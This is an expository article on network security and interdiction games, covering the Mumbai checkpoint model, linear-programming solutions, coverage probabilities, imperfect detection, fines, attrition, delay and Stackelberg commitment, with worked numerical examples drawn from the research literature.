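# Security games in which the defender can stop an attacker along a route

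## The game: routes, checkpoints and payoffs

A network security game is a mathematical model in which an attacker travels through a network to reach something valuable and a defender tries to stop the attacker with a few guards, checkpoints or sensors. The subject belongs to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, and to operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things like patrols and supply. Researchers have applied the model to city streets, subways, smuggling routes and computer networks.

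In 2008 gunmen came ashore in Mumbai and attacked sites in the south of the city. Afterwards the police began to schedule a limited number of inspection checkpoints on the roads. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) models the police's problem as a game on a map of southern Mumbai with about 250 intersections and 600 streets. The attacker lands somewhere on the coast and heads for one of several important buildings. The police can cover perhaps a few dozen streets, and must decide which ones to cover and whether to change them from day to day.

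### The parts of the model

A *network*, or graph, consists of points called *vertices* and links between them called *edges* (many papers write "node" and "arc"). On the Mumbai map, the vertices are intersections and the edges are streets. Tsai, Yin and colleagues, in *Strategic Security Placement in Network Domains with Applications to Transit Security*, model the Seoul subway, with stations as vertices and the train runs between them as edges. They also mention a hacker who takes over one computer after another until they can reach a machine with confidential files. In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), the vertices are the entrances, junctions, checkpoints and target areas of a monitored site, and the edges are its corridors.

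The attacker starts at one of several *entry points* and tries to reach one of several *targets*. Each target has a *target value*, which measures the damage a successful attack there would do. A *route* is a path along the edges from an entry point to a target. The defender has a fixed number of identical checkpoints, and an *allocation* is one placement of all of them. In the Mumbai game, a checkpoint stops everyone who uses its street, so an attack succeeds exactly when no street on the route has a checkpoint. In other versions, an attacker gets past a checkpoint with some probability.

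If an attack succeeds, the attacker gains the target's value and the defender loses the same amount. If it fails, both get zero. The game is therefore *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain always equals the other's loss. This is a strong assumption, since a police force and a terrorist group may rank the same buildings quite differently. Jain and colleagues also assume that both players know the map, the target values and the number of checkpoints.

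A *pure strategy* is a single allocation for the defender or a single route for the attacker. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each pure strategy, as when the police draw each morning's allocation from a weighted lottery. Mixed strategies are compared by their *expected payoff*, which is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. By this measure, an even chance of losing 10 or nothing is equivalent to a certain loss of 5, though a police chief might well prefer one to the other.

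### Two roads and one checkpoint

Suppose there is one entry point on the coast and one target, worth 10. Two separate roads join them, a north road and a south road, with no crossing between. The defender has one checkpoint. Each road may consist of many streets, but a checkpoint on any of them blocks the whole road, so the defender really has only two choices, and so does the attacker. The attacker's payoffs are as follows (the defender's are the same numbers with a minus sign):

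| | Attacker goes north | Attacker goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint on the north road | 0 | 10 |
| Checkpoint on the south road | 10 | 0 |

If the police always guard the same road, an attacker who has watched them for a week takes the other and collects 10. The police can instead choose the north road with probability *p* and the south road with probability 1 − *p*. An attacker who goes north gets through when the checkpoint is in the south, so he expects 10 × (1 − *p*). If he goes south, he expects 10 × *p*. At *p* = 0.7 these are 3 and 7, so an attacker who knows the odds goes south. Whenever *p* is not 0.5, one of the roads gives the attacker more than 5 on average. The police therefore do best with *p* = 0.5, where he expects 5 on either road.

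The attacker can also guarantee 5 by tossing a fair coin between the roads, which avoids the checkpoint half the time wherever it stands. Since the defender can hold the attacker to 5, 5 is the *value* of the game. The two coin tosses form a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. John von Neumann proved that the most the attacker can guarantee equals the least the defender can hold the attacker to in every finite zero-sum game. Jain and colleagues use one consequence of this, that the defender in such a game loses nothing by fixing the odds first and letting the attacker learn them, as long as the day's draw stays secret.

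The defender's best probabilities change when the targets differ in value. If the north road leads to a target worth 10 and the south road to one worth 20, the defender chooses *p*, the probability of guarding the north road, so that 10 × (1 − *p*) = 20 × *p*. This gives *p* = 1/3, so the checkpoint is on the south road two days in three, and the attacker expects about 6.7 on either road.

Even in this small example, the best way for the police to split their time depends on the payoff to a caught attacker. In *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (2025), a caught attacker loses the target's value, whereas the Mumbai attacker gets nothing. The two expressions become 10 × (1 − 2*p*) and 20 × (2*p* − 1). They are equal at *p* = 1/2, so the police should split their time evenly, because an attacker now loses more if caught at the more valuable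 target. With a single target, the change would not affect the best odds, because it rescales and shifts every payoff in the same way.

### The same game as a linear program

A *linear program* is the problem of choosing values for some unknown numbers to make a weighted sum of them as small, or as large, as possible. The values must satisfy a list of restrictions, each an equation or inequality between weighted sums of the unknowns. No unknown is multiplied by another. Standard software solves such problems reliably.

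In the game with two roads and one target, write *n* for the probability that the checkpoint is on the north road and *s* for the probability that it is on the south road. Add a third unknown, *v*, as a ceiling on what the attacker can expect. The program is to make *v* as small as possible, subject to:

- *v* ≥ 10 × *s*, because an attacker who goes north gets through when the checkpoint is in the south;
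- *v* ≥ 10 × *n*, because an attacker who goes south gets through when it is in the north;
- *n* + *s* = 1, with neither number below zero.

The solution is *n* = *s* = 0.5 and *v* = 5, as before. No better solution exists, because adding half of the first inequality to half of the second shows that *v* must be at least 5 × (*n* + *s*), which is 5. The weights in this proof, one half and one half, are also the attacker's best mixed strategy. They match because every linear program has a companion, its *dual*, whose unknowns are weights of this sort. Jain and colleagues obtain the attacker's odds on the Mumbai map from the dual of the defender's program.

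The same method works for any network, with one unknown probability for each allocation and one inequality for each route. The right-hand side is the value of the target at the end of the route, multiplied by the total probability of the allocations that miss the route. Dahan and Amin (2016) recall in *Security Games in Network Flow Problems* that finding an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is equivalent to solving a linear program, as von Neumann showed, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is computationally hard. This explains much of the zero-sum assumption's appeal.

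### How fast the game grows

The recipe is easy to state and soon impossible to carry out. Take a *complete* network, in which an edge joins every pair of vertices, and give the defender five checkpoints and the attacker one entry point and one target:

| Vertices | Edges | Allocations of 5 checkpoints | Routes without loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 252 | 16 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,221,759 | 109,601 |
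| 20 | 190 | about 2 billion | about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |

Jain and colleagues give a still larger count of routes for the network of 20 vertices, about 6.6 × 10¹⁸. Their figure covers all 380 ordered pairs of vertices, as though the attacker could start anywhere and finish anywhere else. OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists 17,403,456,103,284,421 loop-free paths for each pair. Even with one pair, the linear program would have about 2 billion unknowns and an inequality for each of these paths.

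In a real city, only a few streets meet at each intersection, so an attacker has far fewer ways to turn. But cities have more than 20 vertices, and the number of allocations rises steeply with each added checkpoint. There are about 1.5 × 10²¹ ways to allocate ten checkpoints to the 600 streets of southern Mumbai.

### Two lines of research

The older line of research, *network interdiction*, began with supply lines. In *Some Methods for Determining the Most Vital Link in a Railway Network*, written at the RAND Corporation, Wollmer (1963) worked out which piece of track an attacking force should destroy. If the enemy had plenty of trains, the best target was the link whose loss would reduce traffic most. If trains were scarce, it was the link whose loss would force them onto the longest detours. In *Removing Arcs from a Network*, Wollmer (1964) asked which *n* links, if removed, would most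 reduce the flow a network can carry, and suggested that the answer would help planners judge how sensitive a road system is to repairs and accidents.

Neither calculation involves random choice, and neither is much use against infiltrators, who need so few supplies that no bombardment could push a network's capacity below their requirements. *An Interdiction Model for Sparsely Traveled Networks* (Wollmer, 1968) therefore models the problem of catching a traveller on the way as a zero-sum game. The infiltrator knows how likely the interceptor is to guard each place, but not where the guard is on the day. Wollmer randomised the guard's position because a guard who always stands at one point achieves nothing if travellers can bypass it. The game can be written as a linear program, but its payoff table would need a column for every path and be too large to be practical, so Wollmer programmed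 a method that avoids the table. It gave the best odds for one intercepting force and good or best odds for several, on networks of up to 150 vertices and 300 edges.

Drug smuggling revived interest in the game. In *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, Washburn and Wood (1995) had in mind US and allied forces watching the rivers, roads and air routes of Latin America and the Caribbean. One evader picks a path, one interdictor picks an edge to inspect, and each edge has a known probability of detection. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but Washburn and Wood found the best strategies with efficient network-flow methods that do not require listing the paths.

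*Security games*, the younger line, grew out of police work at Los Angeles International Airport. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) describes a program called ARMOR, which the airport police have used since August 2007 to decide at random which inbound roads get a checkpoint. In that model, the adversary watches the police, then chooses one of the roads or stays away, and has no network to cross. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) gives the general form. The defender commits to a mixed strategy over ways of protecting a set of targets, the attacker picks a target, and the payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether the defender covered it. The game need not be zero-sum.

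Tsai and colleagues combined security games with interdiction. Their attacker studies the defender's odds and chooses among targets of unequal value, as in security games, and travels along a route, as in interdiction. For a single target, they could use the solution of Washburn and Wood, who had not given targets different values. For targets of unequal value, they needed a new method, which is exact for one checkpoint and approximate for more. The Mumbai game is the same model, solved exactly for any number of checkpoints.

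### Names, and who moves

These papers name the players inconsistently. The traveller is an infiltrator for Wollmer, an evader for Washburn and Wood, and an attacker in the Mumbai game, but some interdiction papers call the party who blocks the "attacker". Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Critical Infrastructure to Attack and Planning Defenses*, study terrorists who knock out pipelines or power lines, while the "defender" keeps the damaged system running as cheaply as possible. They concede that "defender" is a misnomer and that "system operator" would be better. In the game of Dahan and Amin, the defender sends goods through the network and the attacker cuts edges. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) uses the phrase "an interdictor (attacker)". The label depends on the writer's sympathies, so the blocker is the defender when smugglers use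 the network and the attacker when a pipeline company does. It is therefore safer to identify the players by which one travels than by their labels.

Several related games differ in who can move. In a *search game*, as Jain and colleagues use the term, the patroller moves and the other party hides in one place. In an *ambush game* the patroller waits and the evader travels, as at a checkpoint, but ambush games do not give destinations different values. In an *infiltration game* both sides move.

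Both sides also move in a *pursuit game*, but there the aim is simply to catch or to escape. Tsai and colleagues describe the classic version as a hunter chasing a rabbit that has no particular destination, with each taking one step per round. *GraphChase* (2025) puts such a chase on a road network, where a pursuer captures an evader by coming within a set distance, and calls it an "urban network security game". *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* uses the same name for a game in which the police choose their roads beforehand and stay there.

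## The interdiction function: how blocking enters the payoffs

The payoff table for the two roads had a 0 wherever the checkpoint and the attacker were on the same road and a 10 wherever they were not. Behind it lies a rule about what happens when a given allocation meets a given route, and this rule is the *interdiction function*. For an allocation *X* and a route *A*, *I*(*X*, *A*) is the probability that the defender stops the attacker. If the target at the end of the route is worth *T*, and a stopped attacker gets nothing, the attacker expects

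*T* × (1 − *I*(*X*, *A*)).

Some checkpoints end the attacker's journey, but others take money, time or companions from them, and the formula needs changing for those checkpoints. Two games with the same map, targets and number of checkpoints can therefore have different best plans.

### All or nothing

In the Mumbai game, *I* is 1 if the allocation and the route share at least one street and 0 otherwise, so sharing three streets is no worse for the attacker than sharing one.

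Suppose the police have two checkpoints and draw each morning among three allocations: streets 1 and 2 with probability 0.5, streets 3 and 4 with probability 0.3, and streets 2 and 5 with probability 0.2. An attacker drives along streets 1 and 5 to a building worth 20. He runs into a checkpoint if the police have drawn streets 1 and 2 or streets 2 and 5, which happens with probability 0.7, so he expects 20 × 0.3 = 6. Jain and colleagues write the general calculation as

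attacker's payoff = *T* × Σᵢ (1 − *z*ᵢⱼ) × *x*ᵢ,

where *x*ᵢ is the probability of allocation *i*, and *z*ᵢⱼ is 1 if allocation *i* touches route *j* and 0 if it does not. Adding up the probabilities of whole allocations is legitimate because the police use exactly one allocation a day. Adding up the probabilities of single streets is not, as an example below makes plain.

The formula does not require the locations to be streets. Wei and Walteros give the general version in *Integer Programming Methods for Solving Binary Interdiction Games*. A leader chooses from a set of strategies, a follower chooses from a set of "structures", and *I*(*U*, *S*) equals 1 if strategy *U* makes structure *S* unavailable and 0 otherwise. Any game with such a function is a *binary interdiction game*. The structure can be a route, a spanning tree (a set of edges that joins all the vertices without forming a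 loop) or a sequence of tasks in a schedule. The leader in these games usually makes one fixed choice instead of randomising. The follower then takes the available structure with the lowest cost, and the leader tries either to maximise that cost within a budget or to push it above a set threshold while spending as little as possible. The 0/1 function also works when the leader randomises, since it only supplies the entries of the payoff table.

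Wei and Walteros's follow-up, *On Supervalid Inequalities for Binary Interdiction Games*, narrows the definition. Both players now choose subsets of one common set of elements, and *U* blocks *S* when the two share at least one element, as in the Mumbai rule. The wider definition also covers a defender and an attacker who choose different kinds of things, such as a watchtower on a hill and a route through the valley. Listing the edges that a guard can see from each tower often restores the overlap form.

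### Guarding a vertex instead of an edge

A defender may guard the vertices of a network or its edges. Police may stop cars at a junction or in the middle of a street, and a subway operator will more likely put guards in stations than in tunnels. The same methods work for both cases, because a standard construction turns a vertex into an edge.

We can replace a vertex *v* that the defender can guard with two vertices, *v-in* and *v-out*, joined by a new edge from *v-in* to *v-out*. Every edge that entered *v* now enters *v-in*, and every edge that left *v* now leaves *v-out*. Any route through *v* has to cross the new edge, so guarding this edge has the same effect as guarding *v*. The defender cannot guard the original edges.

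The edges in the split network must be one-way. Each two-way street between *u* and *v* becomes two edges, one from *u-out* to *v-in* and one from *v-out* to *u-in*. If the streets stayed two-way, an attacker could drive into *v-in* and leave along another arriving edge, passing through the junction without crossing the guarded link. Splitting every intersection on the map of southern Mumbai keeps the same routes and gives about 500 vertices and 1,450 one-way edges, of which the defender can guard 250.

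The reverse conversion, from edge to vertex, is simpler and only requires putting a new vertex in the middle of the edge. Since the two forms are interchangeable, it does not matter below whether a guarded location is a junction or a street.

### Why coverage probabilities are not enough

The *coverage probability* of a location is the probability that the defender guards it, considered separately from other locations. These probabilities alone do not determine the payoff, although they summarize the defender's plan compactly. The Mumbai map has only 600 of them, but an astronomical number of allocations.

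Let a route pass through two locations, *a* and *b*, and let the defender guard each of them with probability 1/2. The target is worth 10, and a guard always stops the attacker. The defender can meet this description in several ways:

| How the defender schedules the guards | Chance of stopping the attacker | Attacker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the same days, neither on the other days | 1/2 | 5 |
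| *a* and *b* on alternate days | 1 | 0 |
| A separate coin toss for each location | 3/4 | 2.5 |

In the first schedule, the route has two guards on half the days, and the second guard is wasted because the first already stops the attacker. On the other days the route is open. In the second schedule, the route has exactly one guard every day, so nobody gets through. Both schedules have coverage probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2.

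A planner who knows only the coverage has two obvious ways to estimate the danger to the attacker. Adding the probabilities gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Multiplying the chances of escape gives 1 − (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4. Each method gives the same answer for both of the first two schedules, although the true answers are 1/2 and 1. Adding is right only if the defender never guards both locations on the same day, and multiplying is right if the two guards' timetables are independent. In general

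P(stopped) = P(*a* guarded) + P(*b* guarded) − P(both guarded),

and coverage probabilities give no information about the last term. All they provide is a range. The chance of stopping an attacker on a route is at least the largest coverage probability on it and at most the sum of them (or 1, if the sum is larger).

The defender wants to be at the top of the range, where no two guards are ever on the same route on the same day. This always holds with a single checkpoint, so the method of Tsai and colleagues, which adds up coverage along the route, is exact in that case. With more checkpoints, the map may make it impossible to avoid putting two guards on the same route.

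Jain and colleagues found a small network where this happens. Three parallel edges lead from the entry point to a target worth 1, and a single edge leads from there to a second target worth 2. The defender has two checkpoints. If the defender adds up coverage along each route, the best plan seems to be to cover each parallel edge with probability 3/5 and the last edge with probability 1/5. This plan appears to stop an attack on the nearer target with probability 3/5 and one on the farther target with probability 4/5, which leaves the attacker with an expected payoff of 2/5 either way.

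No lottery over allocations can produce those numbers. Whenever one checkpoint is on the last edge, the other is on a parallel edge, so an attacker who takes that parallel edge to the farther target faces both on the same day, when the defender needed them on different days. An attacker can pick a parallel edge at random and continue to the farther target. The last edge is open with probability 4/5, and on those days both checkpoints are on parallel edges, so he picks the free one with probability 1/3. He gets through with probability 4/15, for an expected payoff of 8/15. (For this case Jain and colleagues state that the defender loses at least 4/5, but their general formula gives 8/15.) The defender's best plan limits the attacker's expected payoff to 4/9. It uses each pair of parallel edges with probability 2/9, and each combination of a parallel edge and the last edge with probability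 1/9.

The gap between 8/15 and 4/9 is modest, but it grows with the value of the farther target. If that target is worth *H*, the attacker gets more than *H*/6 against the plan based on adding. The defender could limit him to 2/3 by always guarding the last edge and putting the other checkpoint on a random parallel edge. At *H* = 100, the defender loses more than 16 with the plan based on adding and less than 1 with the alternative.

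### When a checkpoint can miss

A guard may wave the wrong car through. In the game of Washburn and Wood, the single inspector is at edge *e* with probability *x*ₑ and then detects a passing evader with probability *d*ₑ. Since the inspector is never in two places at once, these chances simply add up along the route:

P(detected) = Σ *x*ₑ × *d*ₑ, summed over the edges of the route.

With inspectors in several places, the attacker has to get past all of them. Vaněk, Yin and colleagues (2012), in *Game-theoretic Resource Allocation for Malicious Packet Detection in Computer Networks*, study a defender who looks for hostile data packets at firewalls and similar machines. Inspecting every packet would slow the network down too much, so machine *i* inspects only a fraction *x*ᵢ of the traffic. Each machine picks its packets independently of the others, so a hostile packet escapes with probability

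(1 − *x*₁) × (1 − *x*₂) × … ,

with one factor for each machine on its path. This is the separate coin toss from the example with *a* and *b*, and here multiplying is correct, since the machines really do toss separate coins. The attacker can also send packets at the same target from several computers, and then needs only one of them to arrive. If two such packets each run a 10% risk of detection, at least one arrives with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

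Imperfect detection also changes how much the timetable matters. Suppose the guards at *a* and *b* each catch only some of the attackers who pass them, and succeed or fail independently of each other:

| Schedule | Guard always succeeds | Guard succeeds half the time | Guard succeeds one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same days | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.095 |
| Alternate days | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Separate coin tosses | 0.75 | 0.4375 | 0.0975 |

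When each guard is unlikely to stop the attacker, the three schedules are nearly equivalent, because the first guard on a given day will probably miss and a second is still useful. Coverage probabilities are therefore a fairly good guide to systems of unreliable sensors but a bad guide to systems of roadblocks.

### What a planner loses by assuming perfect guards

*Network Security Games with Probabilistic Evasion* (2017), from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, measures how much a defender loses by ignoring failed interceptions. Its example is placing radiation sensors to catch smugglers of nuclear material. These sensors are known to miss real sources and to raise false alarms. Each edge in the model has two evasion probabilities, *p* if it is unguarded and a lower one, *p′*, if it is guarded. Even an unguarded edge can carry some risk, because *p* can be less than 1. The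 attacker's payoff is the target's value multiplied by the evasion probability of each edge on the route. The all-or-nothing game is the special case in which *p* is always 1 and *p′* is always 0.

One of their small examples has two routes that share no edge. One leads to a target worth 10 and has three edges, with evasion probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7 when unguarded, so the attacker expects 10 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 3.78. The other leads to a target worth 15. The payoffs under three allocations are:

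| | No guards | Guard on the second route | Guards on both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First route, target worth 10 | 3.78 | 3.78 | 1.26 |
| Second route, target worth 15 | 5.88 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

With no guards, the attacker takes the second route. If one guard is placed there, he switches to the first route, where his expected payoff is still 3.78. A second guard lowers his expected payoff to 1.68. In the all-or-nothing game, one guard on each of these two routes would have stopped him.

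The Sandia researchers proved that a planner who assumes perfect guards can do arbitrarily badly. Their proof uses a network with one valuable target and two minor ones, where two of the three lie behind a shared approach edge. With two guards, the planner puts one on the approach edge and one on the edge to the remaining target, and believes that every target is safe. In the true game, the guard on the approach edge is almost useless, and the attacker's expected payoff is 1 − ε for some small ε. The correct plan always guards the edge directly in front of the valuable target and divides the other guard between the two minor ones, which reduces the attacker's expected payoff to ε/2. As ε shrinks, the ratio between the two payoffs grows without limit.

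Such a network is designed to make the planner do badly, so the researchers also tested randomly generated networks with 15 and 20 vertices and two to five guards. Targets were worth between 10 and 20, and the attacker got past an unguarded edge with probability 0.8 to 0.9 and a guarded one with probability 0.6 to 0.7. For each network, they computed the best plan for the true game and the best plan for the all-or-nothing game, and evaluated both in the true game. They averaged the results over 30 runs.

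The all-or-nothing plan achieved only about half of the correct plan's improvement over having no guards, and this share seemed to fall as the networks got larger. More guards helped it on networks with randomly placed edges, but not on grid-like networks, where all routes have the same length. It did almost 10% better when the researchers lowered the evasion probability on guarded edges to about 0.4, which is closer to the plan's assumption. It did much worse on the random networks with few guards when even an unguarded edge let the attacker through only about 40% of the time. The researchers attribute this to route length. At such rates each extra edge more than halves the attacker's chances, so long routes need little protection, but in the all-or-nothing game a long unguarded route is as good for the attacker as a short one.

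The "about half" figure needs some care because the all-or-nothing planner makes two mistakes at once, assuming that guards never fail and that unguarded edges carry no risk. A planner who was wrong only about the guards might do a good deal better, but the researchers did not test this case. The networks were also tiny compared with a city's. The experiment is good evidence that the error can be large even on networks not designed to produce it, but weaker evidence of its size on any real network.

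Both plans also assume that an attacker's successes on different edges are independent. This is doubtful for many kinds of smuggling. Lead shielding that hides a source from one sensor will probably hide it from the next sensor of the same type, and forged papers that satisfy one officer may well satisfy another. If so, a second sensor on the same route reduces the attacker's chance of success by less than the multiplication implies.

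An earlier version of *Network Security Games with Probabilistic Evasion* gives each edge a normal and a worst-case evasion probability, and assumes that at most a chosen number of edges take the worst-case value at the same time. Suppose a route has three edges with normal evasion probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and worst-case ones of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. If one edge may take its worst-case value, the planner should worry most about the first, because its probability would rise by the largest factor. The rise from 0.2 to 0.4 would double the attacker's chance of getting through, from 0.08 to 0.16. If no edge may take its worst-case value, the planner trusts the normal estimates. If all of them may, the resulting defence can be so cautious that it is unaffordable.

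### Fines

A checkpoint may also let the traveller go on after paying. If the fine is *F* and the traveller pays it at every checkpoint on the way, the expected cost is

*F* × (the expected number of checkpoints on the route).

*Layered Graph Security Games* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024) uses drivers to illustrate the difference between penalties that add up along a route and an interdiction that ends it. A speeding driver can be fined again further down the road, but a drunk driver is off the road after the first arrest.

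With repeated fines, the coverage probabilities are enough to compute the expected payoff. In the example with *a* and *b*, the traveller meets one guard on average under all three schedules, whether this means two guards on half the days or one guard every day. The expected number of meetings is always the sum of the coverage probabilities, which makes games with additive payoffs much easier to solve.

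Public transport lies in between. A passenger without a ticket pays a fine, but in the Dutch and German systems the fine includes a ticket for the rest of the trip, so nobody pays twice. Correa, Harks and colleagues (2014), in *Fare Evasion in Transit Networks*, model an operator who decides how often to inspect each section of the network, with a limit on the total. A passenger who does not buy a ticket chooses the path with the lowest expected cost:

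travel time (in money) + *F* × (1 − the chance of meeting no inspector).

Correa and colleagues treat inspections on different sections as independent, so the chance of meeting no inspector is the product of the chances for each section, as with the data packets. Borndörfer and colleagues had earlier studied almost the same problem using the sum of the inspection probabilities, which turns the passenger's choice into an ordinary shortest-path problem. At low inspection rates, the sum is close to the exact probability of meeting an inspector. If inspectors cover each of three sections 3% of the time, the sum is 9% and the exact figure is 8.7%. At 30% on each section, the sum is 90% but the exact figure is 65.7%, so an operator who relies on the sum will overestimate the deterrent.

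Correa and colleagues compared the two approaches on 5,600 instances based on the Dutch railway, the Amsterdam metro and random networks. Once passengers responded to the exact expected fine, plans based on the sum of the fines were on average 5% worse than Correa and colleagues' own plans. On the Amsterdam metro, their plans were 7.4% better on average, and on some instances more than 20% better. This loss is much smaller than in the Sandia experiment, where the simplified plan misrepresented what guards do, whereas adding up fines only exaggerates a real effect.

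A passenger who has paid the fine has nothing more to fear from inspectors and may also change route. Suppose a trip begins with a section that inspectors cover half the time. The passenger then chooses between a quick section that always has an inspector and a slow section that never does. The slow section adds a delay worth 1, and the fine is 2. A passenger who fixes the route in advance expects to lose 2 either way, because the quick section brings a certain fine, and the slow one brings the delay of 1 plus an even chance of a fine of 2. A passenger who decides on the way takes the quick section if already fined, losing 2, and otherwise takes the slow one, losing 1, for an average of 1.5. Correa and colleagues proved that the ratio in this example, 4/3, is the largest possible, so fixing the route in advance never increases a passenger's expected loss by more than a third.

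### Losses and delays

When a group of attackers meets a group of guards, the result may be that fewer attackers carry on. Hohzaki and Sakai (2017), in *Security Games Taking Account of Invasion Routes and Attrition*, use a rule from the mathematics of warfare, Lanchester's linear law. If *x* attackers meet *y* guards on an edge, the number of attackers left is

max(0, *x* − γ × *y*),

where γ is the number of attackers that one guard can put out of action. Losses accumulate along the route. Ten attackers who meet three guards with γ = 2 are down to four, and one more guard on the next edge leaves two.

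Hohzaki and Sakai measure the payoff by damage. Each edge has a damage rate, which is the damage each surviving attacker does just after crossing it. Suppose the rates on the two edges are 1 and 5. With three guards on the first edge and one on the second, the attackers do 4 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 14 units of damage. With all four guards on the first edge, only two attackers survive it, and the total is 2 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 12. Guards near the entrance protect everything behind them, so with equally effective guards on a single route, the defender should place them as early as possible. The defender has a reason to place guards deeper in the building when several routes meet further on.

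The damage rates can also vary with the type of attacker. In Hohzaki and Sakai's airport example, terrorists do harm along the whole route, so every edge has a positive rate for them. Smugglers do harm only once they leave the terminal, so only their last edge has a positive rate. The defender does not know which type will come, but estimates the probability of each from past incidents and chooses how often to send out each of several security teams.

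Delay is older, and already figured in Wollmer's railway problem of 1963. In the standard modern version, which Yeh (2026), in *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction*, takes from Israeli and Wood, each edge *a* has a length *c*ₐ, and interfering with it adds a delay *d*ₐ. The traveller then takes the shortest route, whose length is

Σ (*c*ₐ + *d*ₐ × *x*ₐ), summed over the edges of the route,

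where *x*ₐ is 1 if the defender has interfered with edge *a* and 0 if not. The defender chooses the edges, within a budget, to make this shortest length as great as possible. The traveller always arrives, so the payoff is a time and no longer a probability.

Yeh uses a small network in which delay works quite differently from blocking. Two routes from the start to the destination have length 2, one through *a* and the other through *b*. A third route, through *c* and *d*, has length 3. Delaying the traveller at only one of *a* and *b* achieves nothing, because the route through the other is just as short. Delaying at both helps until each delay reaches 1. The route through *c* and *d* is then just as short, so any further delay at *a* and *b* has no effect.

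### When the defender moves too

The guards have been stationary so far. If they patrol, the same location can be dangerous for an attacker at noon and safe at one o'clock, so the interdiction function has to depend on time. The usual approach is a *time-expanded network*, which contains one copy of the map for each time step, so that each vertex represents a place at a particular time. Edges run from one copy to the next and represent either moving to another place or waiting in the same one. Patrols and attackers' routes are then both paths through this network.

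Černý and colleagues call such networks layered graphs and define interception move by move. For a move *d* of the defender and a move *a* of the attacker, *R*(*d*, *a*) is 1 if the two moves are "close" enough for the defender to catch the attacker, and 0 if not. The all-or-nothing payoff is the value of the attacker's final position if *R* is 0 for every pair of moves along the two paths, and 0 otherwise. In the additive payoff, the attacker loses 1 for every pair with *R* = 1.

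The modeller decides what "close" means. In their experiments, Černý and colleagues set *R* to 1 when both moves end at the same vertex in the same time step. Under this rule, the defender doesn't stop an attacker who travels the same street in the opposite direction at the same time, because they end at different vertices. To avoid this, the modeller can also set *R* to 1 for two moves along the same street, or for any two moves within the range of a sensor.

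The interdiction rule can also depend on what either player is doing. In a version about terrorism, the attacker has to stay at the target for a certain number of time steps to set up a bomb, and the defender can intercept during these steps but not after the explosion. In a version about poaching in a New York state park, rangers can drive along paved roads in a single time step but cannot catch anyone while driving.

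Since the network now contains time, payoffs can also depend on when the attacker arrives. Černý and colleagues give an attacker who reaches an exit at time *t* without being intercepted a payoff of γᵗ (a different γ from the one in the battles at the airport). A γ below 1 suits military supplies that soldiers at the front are waiting for. With γ = 0.9, an arrival at step 5 is worth 0.59 and an arrival at step 10 is worth 0.35. A γ above 1 makes the payoff rise with time, which suits a hacker who steals more the longer the break-in lasts. In both cases an intercepted attacker gets 0, so the attacker has to weigh safety against timing.

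The choice between additive and all-or-nothing payoffs also affects the attacker. In one example, the attacker reaches two forks in a row and can take the upper or lower branch at each. The defender makes a single choice, to patrol either both upper branches or both lower ones. Under both kinds of payoff, the defender's best strategy is to decide by a fair coin toss. If the attacker pays a fine for each meeting, he expects to pay one fine whichever route he takes, and tossing a new coin at each fork is a good strategy for him.

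Under the all-or-nothing rule, an attacker who switches branches is certain to meet the patrol, since it covers one of the two branches he has used. If he tosses a fresh coin at each fork, the defender catches him with probability 3/4. Tossing one coin at the start and taking the same branch at both forks lowers this to 1/2. The attacker uses each branch half the time under both plans, but the second requires him to remember at the second fork which branch he took at the first.

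## What the defender gains by committing to a random plan

The police in the Mumbai game set the odds of their lottery before the attacker chooses a route, which game theorists call *commitment*. The defender first chooses a mixed strategy. The attacker learns its probabilities, perhaps by watching the roads for some weeks, and picks the route with the highest expected payoff. The defender then draws the day's allocation, which the attacker does not see. To choose the odds, the defender predicts the attacker's route for every possible set of odds and takes the set with the best predicted result. Games in which one player leads and the other responds are called Stackelberg games, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg.

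An and Tambe, in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, give a small example without a network. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell holds the leader's payoff followed by the follower's:

| | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| *b* | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, the leader plays *a*, which yields 1 more than *b* whatever the follower does. The follower then plays *c*, and the leader gets 3. If the leader can commit to *b*, the follower prefers *d*, and the leader gets 4. If the leader instead commits to tossing a fair coin between *a* and *b*, the follower expects 0.5 from *c* and 1 from *d*, so he plays *d* and the leader expects 4.5.

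An and Tambe stop there, but the leader can go a little further. If she plays *a* with probability *p*, the follower expects *p* from *c* and 2 × (1 − *p*) from *d*. He is willing to play *d* as long as *p* is at most 2/3, and if he does, the leader expects 4 + *p*. At *p* = 2/3 he is indifferent, and the leader expects about 4.67 if he plays *d* but only 2.67 if he plays *c*.

### Who wins the ties

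The usual solution is the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, which *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) defines by three conditions. The leader chooses the mixed strategy that is best for her, given how the follower will respond to each strategy she could choose. The follower always plays a best reply. If he has several, he chooses the one that is best for the leader. In the example, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium is *p* = 2/3 with the reply *d*.

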